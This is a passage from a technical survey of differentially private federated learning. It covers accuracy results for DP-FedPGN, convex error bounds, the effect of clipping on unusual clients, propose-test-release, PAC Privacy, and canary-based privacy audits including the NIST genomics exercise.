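| DP-FedSAM | 21.8% | 32.3% | 77.5% |
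| DP-FedPGN | 37.4% | 53.3% | 85.1% |
| DP-FedPGN with smoothing | 42.9% | 60.1% | 87.5% |

DP-FedPGN was 11 percentage points more accurate than DP-FedAvg at ε = 8, but even the best method scored 27 points lower than it did without privacy. The guarantees are also weaker than they look because δ is 1/500, one over the number of clients. With δ that large, a method could publish one random client's data in full and still satisfy the guarantee.

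The experiment doesn't establish that flatness caused the gain. Reusing the previous global step also averages noise over several rounds, which could account for the gain, and the comparison doesn't include DP-FedAvg with the same kind of momentum. The convergence proof assumes no update is longer than C, but the experiments set C to the median length, so about half of the updates exceed it.

The results for DP-FedSAM conflict. Shi and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it did worse than DP-FedAvg on every image task but slightly better on three of four language tasks with a pretrained model.

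Shi and colleagues also try to reduce noise by keeping only the largest coordinates of each noisy update. In their convergence bound, the noise term shrinks in proportion to the share of coordinates kept. But choosing the largest coordinates after adding noise tends to keep those with large noise. If an update contained only noise, keeping the largest tenth of its coordinates would retain 44% of the squared noise, not 10%.

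### Limits for convex models

For convex models, theorists can compare an algorithm's error with the smallest error that any private method could achieve. Auddy and colleagues make this comparison for example-level privacy when each client adds its own noise and the server may try to infer information about clients' data. They assume that the average loss over the population is smooth and strongly convex, and that all clients' data come from the same distribution. They measure error as the expected squared distance between the trained parameters and the best ones.

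The noise term in their bounds follows from the noise that each client adds, which has standard deviation 2C√T/(μn) per coordinate. In the average over m clients, the squared length of the noise is

4dC²T/(μ²mn²).

A typical gradient in the paper's setting has a length proportional to √d, so C² must be proportional to d to avoid clipping bias. This makes the noise term proportional to d²T/(μ²mn²). The table gives the paper's upper bounds for equal-sized clients, without constants and with N = mn.

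| Method | Rounds needed | Upper bound on squared error |
|---|---|---|
| FedSGD | About log(Nd) | d/N + d² log(Nd)/(μ²mn²) |
| FedHybrid | About log m | d/N + d² log(m)/(μ²mn²) |
| FedAvg | A fixed number T | d/N + d²/n² + d²TK/(μ²mn²) |
| FedNewton | 2 | d/N + d²/(μ²mn²) |

In FedSGD, each client sends one gradient per round. FedHybrid starts with one round of FedAvg and continues with FedSGD. FedNewton runs one round of FedAvg and then takes a Newton step, in which each client uses the curvature of its loss as well as the gradient.

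The term d/N is the ordinary statistical error without privacy. FedAvg's extra term, d²/n², does not contain m, so adding clients of the same size cannot reduce it. This term comes from the bias of estimates made from small samples. For example, if each client estimates the rate of an exponential distribution by maximum likelihood from 11 examples, its estimate is on average 10% too high. Averaging the estimates of a million clients removes the random error but leaves the 10% bias. FedSGD avoids this because it averages gradients, which have no such bias, before solving the problem.

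For a fixed d, FedAvg therefore matches the ordinary statistical error only if the number of clients m is at most about √N, where N is the total number of examples. With a million examples, that is 1,000 clients. FedNewton removes enough of the bias to allow about N^(2/3), or 10,000 clients. In a simulation that divided 20,000 examples among more and more clients, FedAvg's error rose fastest. The bound for FedAvg assumes that clients train almost to their local minimum and communicate only a few times, so it does not rule out better results with short local training and many rounds.

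Auddy and colleagues also prove a lower bound for μ below 1. Up to constants, no method in the class they consider can guarantee a squared error below

d / [m · min(n, n²μ² log(1/μ)/d)].

The minimum acts as the client's effective sample size. If we ignore the logarithm and set d = 100 and μ = 0.5, a client with 400 examples has an effective sample size of 400, but a client with 100 examples has one of 25.

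FedSGD and FedHybrid match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, and so does FedNewton when m is small enough. However, the lower bound applies to methods that use fresh examples in every round, whereas these algorithms reuse examples. None of the bounds covers deep networks, which do not satisfy the convexity assumption.

The bounds also explain why training for too many rounds increases the error. Early rounds quickly reduce the distance to the optimum. But the designer must fix the number of rounds, T, in advance and divide the privacy budget among them, so planning more rounds adds more noise to each one. Suppose each round halves the squared error from a starting value of 1, and the noise contributes 0.001T. The total error is 0.036 after 5 rounds, 0.011 after 10, 0.05 after 50 and 0.10 after 100. Auddy and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of logistic regression.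 With μ = 2, the error rose sharply above that of non-private training after about 100 iterations.

### Who bears the cost

Clipping shortens the longest updates most, and these often come from clients whose data differ from everyone else's. In the earlier example, clipping reduced the influence of the client with its minimum at 4, which moved the model from 0.67 to −0.5. That client's loss rose from 5.6 to 10.1, while the loss of each of the other two fell from 1.4 to 0.1.

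Noise also affects rare data more. With 1,000 clients, C = 1 and z = 10, each parameter of the average receives noise with standard deviation 0.01. If only ten clients use a certain word, they can move that word's parameter by at most 10/1,000 = 0.01, even if they devote their whole updates to it. Five hundred clients could move it by up to 0.5.

The experimental evidence on how clipping and noise affect unusual clients is indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that clipping reduces accuracy more when clients' data differ, but they report average accuracy, not accuracy per client. Chushig-Muzo and colleagues found that strong privacy noise generally reduced macro-F1 more than accuracy, which suggests that rare classes are affected most. However, a rare class is not the same as an unusual client, and their federations had only five clients. Zhang and colleagues also observed similar client updates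 in some networks, which suggests that the harm from clipping can be small.

Clients that ask for more privacy can also lose influence. In *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026), each client chooses its own privacy budget. Clients with strict budgets add more noise, so the server selects them less often. This selection method improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 10%, but it also changes the training objective to give more weight to clients with loose budgets. Data from a patient with a sensitive medical condition, the paper's example of a client with a strict budget, would count for less.

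Better clipping can reduce some of these differences, but a strong client-level guarantee limits what any method can learn from a small group. Suppose only five clients have data on a rare condition, and the run satisfies μ = 0.1. For the five together, μ is 0.5, so their data can raise the chance that the trained model correctly answers a question about the condition by at most 20 percentage points.

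## Using agreement among clients to reduce noise

DP-FedAvg adds enough noise in every round to hide a client whose update points in the opposite direction from everyone else's. Updates from clients with similar data rarely differ that much. Suppose 1,000 clients each send the average of 400 numbers between −1 and 1, all drawn from the same population. Replacing a client that holds only ones with a client that holds only minus ones would change the overall average by 2/1,000 = 0.002, so this is the average's sensitivity. But each client's average has a standard error of at most 1/√400 = 0.05, and exchanging one ordinary client for another typically changes the overall average by only 0.00007.

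If the server adds noise in proportion to the spread of the clients' averages, the result can leak private information, because the spread itself depends on the clients' data. Suppose all 1,000 clients send exactly 0. The spread is zero, so the server publishes 0 without noise. If one client sends 1 instead, the spread is positive and the published number is almost never exactly 0. Anyone who sees an exact 0 therefore knows that this client did not send 1.

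### Propose, test, release

Dwork and Lei introduced a method in 2009, propose-test-release, that avoids this problem. The designer fixes the amount of noise in advance, and the data determine only whether the server publishes a result.

The double-well example from the section on stability shows how agreement among clients can reduce the noise needed. Suppose each of 1,001 clients now holds one example, either 1 or −1. If they split 501 to 500, replacing one client can move the minimiser by about 2, so output perturbation calibrated to the worst case needs σ = 2 for μ = 1. If they split 900 to 101, replacing one client leaves the majority unchanged and moves the minimiser by at most 0.00025.

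1. **Propose.** Before seeing the data, the designer proposes a sensitivity of 0.00025.
2. **Test.** The server counts how many clients it would have to replace to reach a dataset on which this bound fails. The nearest one has a split of 501 to 500, so the count is 399. Replacing one client changes the count by at most 1, and Laplace noise of scale 1/ε hides that change.
3. **Release or refuse.** If the noisy count exceeds ln(1/(2δ))/ε, the server publishes the minimiser with Gaussian noise fitted to the proposed bound. Otherwise it publishes only a refusal.

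For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the threshold is 10.8, so a count of 399 almost always passes. The release then needs noise with σ = 0.00025 for μ = 1, which is 8,000 times less than in the worst case. The total privacy loss is the sum of the losses from the test and the release.

The privacy guarantee holds for every dataset. If the proposed bound fails, the count is 0, and noise lifts it over the threshold only with probability δ. If the count is at least 1, the minimiser of every neighbouring dataset is within 0.00025 of the current one, so the Gaussian noise is sufficient. When a dataset is unstable, the server usually refuses to answer, but clients' privacy is still protected. For example, with a split of 505 to 496, the count is 4 and the server refuses 99.9% of the time.

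The count is easy to compute here. For a deep network, it would be the number of clients that have to change before training becomes unstable, and nobody knows how to compute that.

### Client-level privacy with √n fewer clients

When each client holds n examples from the same distribution, the clients' averages lie within about 1/√n of each other, so hiding any one client's contribution takes less noise. *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2023) extends this noise reduction from averages to every learning task that has an example-level private algorithm.

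Suppose such an algorithm needs P/ε + S examples, where S is the number required without privacy and P/ε is the extra number that privacy requires. Then some client-level algorithm does the task almost as reliably with about

P/(ε²√n) + S/n + 1/ε

clients, leaving out logarithmic factors. For P = S = 100,000, ε = 1 and n = 100, that is 11,000 clients. Keeping one example per client and discarding the rest also gives client-level privacy, but it would take 200,000 clients. Researchers had already found savings of √n for estimating means, for convex optimisation and for learning how common different categories are. The theorem gives these results a common explanation.

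The proof starts from an algorithm with an example-level guarantee of ε′, which means that replacing one example changes the logarithm of any output's probability by at most ε′. Replacing all n of a client's examples can change it by as much as nε′, but only if every replacement shifts it in the same direction. When the examples are random draws from one distribution, the shifts partly cancel, as in a random walk, and the total varies by only about ε′√n. For the phone with 500 messages, client-level ε = 1 would then require an ε′ of about 0.045 per message instead of 0.002, before logarithmic factors.

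This argument covers only clients whose data look like random draws, but differential privacy has to cover a client with any data. Ghazi and colleagues therefore add a form of propose-test-release:

1. The server draws a random number R.
2. It searches for R clients whose removal leaves a stable dataset. Stable here means that the output probabilities hardly depend on which small group of the remaining clients the algorithm leaves out.
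3. If no such R clients exist, the server refuses to answer.
4. Otherwise, it picks one such set at random, removes further random clients up to a fixed total, and runs the example-level algorithm on the rest.

The randomness of R hides whether the dataset contains one more or one fewer unusual client. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the fixed total is nearly 200 clients, so a federation of a few hospitals is too small.

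The privacy guarantee again holds for every dataset. Only the accuracy guarantee assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one distribution, because otherwise the test may return no answer.

The theorem is impractical to apply. The running time grows at least in proportion to the number of possible outputs, and a model with 100 32-bit parameters has 2³²⁰⁰ of them. The logarithmic factors are also large. In one version of the theorem, the main term is log(1/δ)^1.5/(ε√n) times the number of clients needed with one example each. For δ = 10⁻⁶, this factor drops below 1 only when n exceeds about 2,600 for ε = 1, or about 260,000 for ε = 0.1. Ghazi and colleagues think the extra factor of 1/ε may be avoidable but leave the question open.

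An earlier conversion relies on pseudo-global stability. An algorithm has this property if, given a shared random string, it produces the same output on a large fraction of random datasets, such as half. Each client can then run the algorithm alone with the shared string, and the server privately picks the most common answer. About log(1/δ)/ε clients are enough, but each needs roughly N² examples if the original algorithm needed N.

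Some tasks allow a larger reduction in the number of clients needed, even with δ = 0. To choose among candidate classifiers, the server can score each one by counting the clients for whom it misclassifies at least one example. Each client then changes any score by at most 1, however many examples it holds. Ghazi and colleagues show that the number of clients needed falls roughly as 1/n, rather than 1/√n, until n reaches the inverse of the target error rate.

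### Faster algorithms for convex models

For convex losses, Lowy, Liu and Asi (2024), in *Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, replace the exhaustive search with a check that the server can carry out quickly. Their simplest algorithm works in phases, each with new clients:

1. The server divides the clients into G groups and trains one model on each group's pooled data, using every example once. All groups start from the same model.
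2. It computes the share of pairs of models that lie within a distance τ of each other, with Laplace noise. If the share is below 80%, it stops.
3. It keeps a model if at least two-thirds of the models lie within 2τ of it, and drops the model if fewer than half do. In between, it keeps the model with a probability that rises gradually from 0 to 1.
4. It averages the models it kept and adds Gaussian noise proportional to τ/G.

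Step 3 needs the gradual rise because changing one client can alter a model's neighbour count by 1. With a sharp cut-off, that change could remove several models at once.

The distance τ can be small because two training runs on independent samples from one distribution drift apart in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, compared with the number of steps itself in the worst case. However, the proof multiplies the square root by 1,000 and by a logarithm. For 10,000 clients with 100 examples each and a model with 10,000 parameters, τ is smaller than the worst-case distance only after more than 500 million steps, and the whole dataset has a million examples. A practical version would need a much smaller τ, and the proof would then no longer guarantee that the test will pass.

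A second algorithm removes outlying client gradients during training and achieves the best possible error up to logarithmic factors. The part of that error due to privacy is proportional to √d/(εm√n), so it shrinks as n, the number of examples per client, grows. Converting an example-level guarantee in the usual way gives √d/(εm), which does not improve with n.

The main advance is that the algorithm needs fewer gradient computations. In the same example, with ε = 1 and a 1-smooth loss, the bound is about 6 million, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with a billion for the earlier algorithm that also worked without restrictive assumptions. For non-smooth losses, the bound falls from 10¹⁸ to 10⁸.

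### What survives when clients' data differ

Privacy survives, because none of these guarantees depends on similar data. The saving in noise may not. Suppose that examples vary with a standard deviation of 1 within each client, and that the clients' own long-run averages vary with a standard deviation of h. The average of one client's n examples then has a standard deviation of

√(1/n + h²).

With h = 0.1, the spread is 0.14 for n = 100 and 0.10 for n = 10,000. A hundred times more data per client reduces it by less than 30%, and no amount of data brings it below 0.1.

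Tests for agreement can also exclude minorities of clients. Suppose the server applied steps 2 and 3 above to individual clients, 70% of whom agree with each other while the other 30% agree on something else. Only 58% of pairs would match, so the server would stop. With a 95% to 5% split, about 90% of pairs would match, and the server would continue but drop the entire minority. Clipping would leave those clients some influence.

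Grouping clients at random makes the groups more alike but requires more noise. With groups of 25, the group averages lie five times closer together than individual clients do, but there are only 1/25 as many groups as clients, so the noise has to be five times as large.

### PAC Privacy

*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2023) sets the noise from an observed spread. It can do this because it defines the secret differently. The attacker may know an entire pool of records, and the secret is which random subset of the pool the algorithm used. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.

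1. The designer chooses a way of drawing subsets, for instance one that includes each record with probability ½.
2. The designer runs the algorithm on many such subsets and measures how the output varies.
3. The designer draws one subset as the real one, runs the algorithm on it, and adds Gaussian noise fitted to the measured variation.

The noise keeps the mutual information between the subset and the output below a budget B. Mutual information is the average amount the output reveals about the subset, measured here in natural-log units. If the output is one number with variance s² across subsets, noise of variance σ² limits the mutual information to ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²), which is less than s²/(2σ²). Setting σ² = s²/(2B) therefore meets the budget, and *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) uses this rule for database queries. When the output has many coordinates, noise is needed only in the directions in which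 the output varies across subsets.

An algorithm whose results barely depend on the subset thus gets less noise automatically, without any proof of its stability. The rule still often adds more noise than the privacy budget requires. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, prove that it uses the full budget only when the noisy output has a Gaussian distribution.

The budget limits every inference attack, because a guess computed from the output cannot carry more information about the subset than the output does. If each record has a 50% chance of being in the subset, an attacker who guesses membership correctly with probability p must satisfy

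p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)) ≤ B.

A budget of 0.25 limits p to 83.8%, and a budget of 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001) limits it to 52.2%. For a small budget B, p is at most about ½ + √(B/2).

PAC Privacy can need more noise than differential privacy. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 bits, half of them ones, and we publish the average of a random 500. The average has a standard deviation of 0.016 across subsets. Limiting the accuracy of membership guesses to 55% requires a budget of B = 0.005, which means adding noise with standard deviation σ = 0.16. The Gaussian mechanism gives the same limit with σ = 0.008, because one record moves the average by at most 0.002. PAC Privacy needs 20 times as much noise here because its budget covers everything about the subset, and replacing half the data moves the average much further than replacing one record. *Private Linear Regression with Differential Privacy and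 PAC Privacy* (Yang, 2024) instead measures the effect of single records, which would reduce σ to about 0.007.

The method is more useful where nobody has a good sensitivity bound. Sridhar, Xiao and Devadas (2024) applied it to support vector machines, random forests, principal component analysis and K-means clustering. According to Yang, it works particularly well when an algorithm's instability is superficial, as with K-means, whose output can differ between runs without a change in meaning. Neural network weights have the same problem because hidden units can swap places, so recent work protects predictions rather than weights.

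### Results for predictions and generated text

*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) trains 128 models on random halves of a pool, with every record in exactly 64 halves. One model, chosen at random, is the real one. For each query, each model predicts a label. If all 128 agree, the server returns that label without noise. Otherwise, it adds noise to the real model's vote and returns the label with the highest score.

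Users can choose later queries based on earlier answers. After each answer, the server calculates how probable each subset would seem to an ideal attacker, and it fits the next noise to the disagreement weighted by those probabilities. Zhu and colleagues prove that the budgets add up with this method, so T answers with a budget of b each use at most bT in total. With b = 2⁻³², an attacker who has seen a million answers can guess membership correctly at most 51.08% of the time.

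The table shows test accuracy with and without that protection.

| Task | Whole pool, no noise | Half the pool, no noise | Half the pool, b = 2⁻³² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 87.4% | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 97.4% | 95.8% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 84.0% | 77.8% | 56.1% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 87.1% | 85.1% | 69.1% |

The loss is smallest when models trained on different halves mostly agree. Tightening b from 2⁻¹⁶ to 2⁻³² hardly changes accuracy, because noise affects only the queries on which the models disagree, and the answers to those are already close to random.

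For comparison, Zhu and colleagues cite 72.3% as the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 for differentially private training at ε = 1 without public data. Their system could answer about 477 million queries before its limit on the success rate of membership guesses rose to the limit for ε = 1. However, the owner of a differentially private model can publish it and allow unlimited queries. To produce a publishable model, they used their system to label 210,000 public images and trained a new model on the highest-confidence labels. That model reached 91.9% accuracy, with the success rate of membership guesses limited to 50.49%.

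Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, applied the same idea to text, with 128 fine-tuned versions of the small language model GPT-2 voting on each token. With b = 2⁻³² per token, the system kept 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning on private text. They also compared it with PMixED, a differentially private method that blends private models with a public one. At equal limits on membership inference, their system kept 98% of the gain available without noise for outputs of 100 to a million tokens, while PMixED kept at most 56%.

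The system still leaked a memorised string in the tests. It produced the string about equally often whether or not the real model had trained on it, and attackers could not tell which was the case. Hiding which subset was real does not stop the models from repeating what the pool contains.

### How the promise differs from differential privacy

PAC Privacy assumes that the data are drawn by a known random process, and it protects only what is uncertain given that process. If a hospital trains on a random half of its patient list, the guarantee hides which patients were in that half, but not who is on the list.

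The noise can reveal who is in the pool. Suppose a model outputs B for some question if it trained on a particular patient's record, and A otherwise. If the patient is in the pool, 64 models output A and 64 output B, and under a tiny budget the noise makes each answer close to a coin toss. If the patient is not in the pool, the answer is always A. An attacker can tell the two cases apart by repeating the question a few times. This is the same leak as the exact 0 at the start of the section. It does not violate PAC Privacy, which assumes the attacker already knows the pool, but differential privacy for the pool would limit it.

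Mutual information is also an average, so it can be low even if a system occasionally reveals everything. A system that reveals the real subset once in 1,000 runs, and otherwise reveals nothing, has a mutual information of ln(128)/1,000, or about 0.005, which is the level that limits membership guesses to 55%. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, such a system would need a δ of about 0.001, which is usually too large to accept. Xiao and Devadas show that differential privacy implies some level of PAC Privacy once the distribution of the data is given, but the reverse does not hold in general.

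### Prospects in federated training

Nobody appears to have published an application of PAC Privacy to federated training. Zhu and colleagues name stochastic gradient descent as a possible future use of their composition theorem. Zhang, Ezzeldin and colleagues (2024) discuss a related approach in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*. It bounds the information that leaks through secure aggregation by treating the other clients' updates as noise.

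A client-level version of PAC Privacy would repeat the entire federated training on random halves of the clients. With 128 halves, each client would take part in 64 training runs instead of one, and clients would have to trust the server with all 128 results. MIT's *A new way to look at data privacy* acknowledges that repeated training can require a lot of computation even outside federated learning. It suggests making training more stable, which would reduce both the number of runs needed to measure how much the results vary and the noise needed to hide that variation.

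## Measured leakage compared with the proven bound

In a privacy audit, the auditor attacks a training run and estimates ε from the attack's success rate. If the attack succeeds more often than the proven ε allows, the proof or the code contains a mistake. If it succeeds less often, the proof may overestimate the leakage, or the attack may be too weak.

### From error rates to ε

In the classical audit, an auditor trains a model many times and includes a chosen client in half of the runs. An attacker guesses from each result whether the client took part. Differential privacy limits both of the attacker's error rates, and solving those limits for ε gives

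ε ≥ max{ln[(1 − δ − FPR)/FNR], ln[(1 − δ − FNR)/FPR]},

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

Suppose the auditor trains 500 models with the client and 500 without. The attacker wrongly says "member" for 25 of the models trained without the client, an FPR of 5%, and misses the client in 200 of the models trained with it, an FNR of 40%. With a negligible δ, the second term is larger, and the estimate is ln(0.60/0.05) ≈ 2.5.

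This is only a point estimate, and the attacker may have been lucky. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how auditors obtain a statistically valid lower bound by replacing each error rate with the upper end of its confidence interval. Here the upper limits are 7.3% and 44.4%, which hold jointly with at least 95% confidence, so the lower bound on ε is ln(0.556/0.073) = 2.0. The auditor has to fix the attack's threshold in advance, because picking the best threshold afterwards inflates the result.

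The number of trials also limits how high the lower bound can go, as *UniAud* (2025) points out. If the attacker made no mistakes in the 1,000 trials, the point estimate would be infinite, but the lower bound would be only 4.9. Certifying a leak of ε = 10 would take over 160,000 trained models, even with a perfect attack.

Assuming that the noise is Gaussian gives a much higher lower bound on ε from the same data. Error rates of 5% and 40% correspond to μ = 1.9, or ε = 9.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the upper confidence limits on those rates give a lower bound of 7.6, compared with 2.0 without the assumption. The higher bound is valid only if the noise is in fact Gaussian, and faulty noise is one of the things an audit should detect.

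### Canary clients

Federated training can take weeks, so repeating it a thousand times is usually impractical. Auditors instead insert canaries, which are artificial records or clients, and look for traces of them.

*CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) introduced an early method for measuring leakage in federated learning. A rogue client constructs a training example, called a canary, whose gradient is almost at right angles to the other clients' updates. To audit a round, the server freezes the model and runs 100 mock rounds, about half of them with the canary. The auditor estimates ε for the audited round from the errors an attack makes in detecting the canary, then uses composition to extend the estimate to the whole training run. The measured ε per round was four to five times lower than the theoretical value. For a model trained on photographs of faces with a proven ε of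 50, the estimate for the whole run was about 6. Part of that gap may come from the method, because 100 trials cannot give an estimate above 3.89 for any round.

Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-Shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, avoid both the mock rounds and the crafted examples.

1. The auditor adds canary clients to the population and gives each one a random direction. Whenever a canary takes part, it sends an update of the full clipping length in its direction.
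2. The server trains the model as usual.
3. The auditor computes the cosine of the angle between each canary's direction and the final model.
4. For a random direction that played no part in training, this cosine follows approximately N(0, 1/d). The auditor fits a second normal distribution to the canaries' cosines and calculates ε from the two distributions.

In a model with millions of parameters, random directions are almost perpendicular to one another and to the real updates. A thousand canaries therefore act like a thousand nearly separate experiments within one run.

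For example, a single Gaussian release with a million coordinates, C = 1 and σ = 4.22 has ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The noise vector has a length of about 4,220, so a canary's expected cosine is 1/4,220, or 0.00024. Chance alone produces cosines with a standard deviation of 0.001. The expected cosine divided by this standard deviation is 0.24, which is the release's μ. One canary is too noisy to show a shift this small, but the average cosine of 1,000 canaries has a standard error of 0.00003.

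Andrew and colleagues prove that, for a single Gaussian release, the estimate approaches the true ε as d grows. They also simulate such releases with √d canaries each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of 50 estimates.

| True ε | Estimate, d = 10⁴ | Estimate, d = 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.89 ± 0.71 | 10.0 ± 0.10 |
| 3 | 3.00 ± 0.46 | 3.00 ± 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.98 ± 0.41 | 1.00 ± 0.07 |

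The proof does not cover a whole training run, where nobody knows the true ε.

### What different observers can detect

Andrew and colleagues tested the method on a word-prediction model with 4.1 million parameters, trained on Stack Overflow posts. Each of 341,000 clients took part in exactly one of 2,048 rounds. Adding 1,000 canaries lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

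The measurement for an observer who sees every round uses the largest cosine between a canary and any single round's change to the model. The table compares this observer with one who sees only the final model. The lower bounds hold with 95% confidence and cannot exceed about 6.24 with this number of canaries.

| Proven ε | All rounds: estimate | All rounds: lower bound | Final model: estimate | Final model: lower bound |
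|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise (∞) | 45,800 | 6.24 | 4.60 | 2.88 |
| 300 | 382 | 6.24 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 89.4 | 5.05 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 2.69 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

The estimate of 382 is above the proven limit of 300, so these estimates can be too high as well as too low. The all-rounds estimates for proven limits of 100 and 300 are still close enough to those limits to suggest that the attack is strong.

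At a proven ε of 30, the all-rounds estimate drops to 2.69, probably because the attacker does not know when each client took part. At this ε, a canary's update stands out from the noise by about 4.3 standard deviations in its own round. But the largest of 2,048 purely random values is typically about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, which is easy to confuse with a real signal. The proven bound assumes an attacker who knows the round. A server operator who selects the clients does know it, so the low estimate does not apply to that operator.

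The final-model estimates are low even without noise, when the proven ε is infinite. The other clients' updates hide the canaries as noise would. An attacker who knew those updates could subtract them, and differential privacy is meant to protect against that attacker too. Andrew and colleagues therefore warn against reading their estimate as a formal bound on worst-case leakage.

Results on handwritten characters were similar. With a proven ε of 33.8, the estimate was 17.9 for all rounds and 1.20 for the final model. On both datasets, estimates rose sharply when each canary took part two, four or eight times instead of once.

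Andrew and colleagues also compared their method with CANIFE on a small image classifier with a proven ε of 34.5. CANIFE estimated ε at 0.88, and their method estimated it at 6.8. A separate attack with random canaries produced a lower bound of 1.82, so CANIFE's estimate is too low for a client that can send any update it likes. However, in CANIFE, Maddock and colleagues assume that the rogue client controls only its training data, as on phones whose software prevents tampering with updates. Some of the difference between the two estimates therefore comes from CANIFE's weaker attacker.

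### One-run audits since 2023

Most recent work on audits concerns central training and single records. In the audit Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski introduced in 2023, the auditor flips a coin for each of many canary records, trains a model once with only the records whose coins came up heads, and then guesses how each coin landed. Under ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If 90 out of 100 guesses are right, the point estimate for ε is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and the 95% lower bound is 1.6.

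The calculation is harder when δ is positive because a single rare failure can expose all the canaries at once. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) notes that training on every canary simultaneously breaks the independence that ordinary confidence intervals require. The original method allows for joint failures with a correction that grows with the number of canaries, which makes its bounds loose.

Xiang and colleagues drop that correction. Their main theorem is that no private algorithm can make the auditor's guesses more accurate than releasing each coin independently would. They then obtain lower bounds that almost reach the true ε for the Gaussian mechanism.

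The theorem is false. Consider a program that publishes all 100 coins with probability 0.1 and otherwise publishes nothing. It satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.1, yet all 100 guesses are correct in at least 10% of runs. If the program instead released each coin independently with probability 0.1, the chance of 100 correct guesses would be 0.55¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. The audit would therefore wrongly report a violation in at least 10% of runs, although its stated error rate is 5%. A smaller δ does not remove the problem, since an algorithm that satisfies μ-GDP can also use one shared random draw to make all its outputs reliable or unreliable together.

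The method can still give good estimates for DP-SGD, where the noise in different directions is independent and the canaries' gradients can be nearly orthogonal. But the confidence level depends on that structure, so it does not hold for every private algorithm.

Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, make such assumptions openly. Their audit keeps each canary's score, whereas earlier audits reduced it to a yes-or-no guess and so lost information. It fits one normal distribution to the scores of the included canaries and another to those of the excluded canaries, then computes ε from the least revealing pair that fits the data. For CIFAR-10 training with a proven ε of 8, this gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 3.3 from the method of Steinke and his co-authors and 4.7 from a refinement by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri.

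The bound of 6.7 requires that every canary's gradient have the full clipping length and that other records' gradients not affect its score. The auditor sees every training step, and for such an observer the result largely rules out a much smaller ε.

Stronger attacks can also raise the measured lower bounds. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) reports that one did so by up to a factor of three in some settings on CIFAR-10.

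### The NIST genomics exercise

NIST (2025) ran its genomics exercise to learn how well noise added by the clients protects them when the central server is untrusted. In the soybean task described earlier, the server was the attacker. It colluded with one of the four clients and could only query the models.

The attacker also had two sets of labelled records for each client, one mixing members with non-members and one containing only non-members. Neither set had more than 95 records, and each record had 125,767 features. This is far too little data to train the imitation models that many strong attacks use to learn to tell members from non-members.

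De Carvalho Bertoli instead trained seven simple attack models on each target's answers. He then trained a final classifier on their outputs and the target's loss, using the colluding client's known members. The table gives the share of the 73 challenge records that his attack and the best other entry assigned correctly. Random assignment gets about 26% right. The last column comes from his separate simulation of federated training, not from the models under attack.

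| Privacy level | His attack | Best other entry | Model accuracy in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 53.4% | 30.1% | About 93% |
| ε = 200 | 38.4% | 28.8% | 80–85% |
| ε = 10 | 24.7% | 27.4% | 16–47% |

With four classes, an accuracy of 16% to 47% means the model at ε = 10 learned little or nothing. The simulation also gave the clients similar data, which usually makes federated training easier.

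The sample is small, so the fall from 53.4% to 38.4% is a difference of only 11 records, and the 95% confidence interval for the score at ε = 10 runs from about 15% to 36%. The unprotected models also used batch normalisation and a different optimiser, so some of the first drop may come from those choices rather than from the noise.

Low scores in the exercise are also easy to mistake for leakage. Midway through it, Mitchell (2025) reported in *Developing Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* that most teams re-identified 20% to 30% of records, even with differential privacy. Random assignment does equally well. NIST also counted each team's best of up to three attempts per update, and the best of three independent random entries would average about 30%.

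De Carvalho Bertoli also measured how many of the colluding client's 13 members each attack could find at a false positive rate of at most 1%. At ε = 200, an attack based on the loss alone found none, but his combined attack found four. At ε = 10, neither found any. Finding none of 13 members is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate of up to 21%.

NIST's own account, *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026), is less favourable to differential privacy. It reports that models at ε = 10, ε = 200 and without noise differed greatly in usefulness but resisted the most successful membership attacks about equally well. The best attack on the most vulnerable client had a success rate of 80%. The organisers also saw membership attacks succeed at noise levels well above those that made the models useless for their intended task.

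That is hard to reconcile with de Carvalho Bertoli's table, in which no entry clearly beats chance at ε = 10. However, his scores pool all the clients, while the 80% concerns only one, and leakage could vary a lot between clients because they held between about 50 and 200 records. The accounts also differ on how useful the models were. De Carvalho Bertoli's simulated model failed at ε = 10, whereas the organisers chose values of ε at which every client's model, except the smallest client's, reached at least 70% accuracy on its training data. Both findings can be true, because a model can do well on its training data and poorly on new data. NIST recommends finding ways to reduce the genetic data to far fewer dimensions before private training, so that the model can tolerate more noise.

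### Why measurements fall below the bound

A weak attack or an inefficient statistical method can by itself explain a large gap between measured leakage and the proven bound. The one-run bounds of 3.3 and 6.7, both for a proven ε of 8, differ because the auditor used the scores in different ways.

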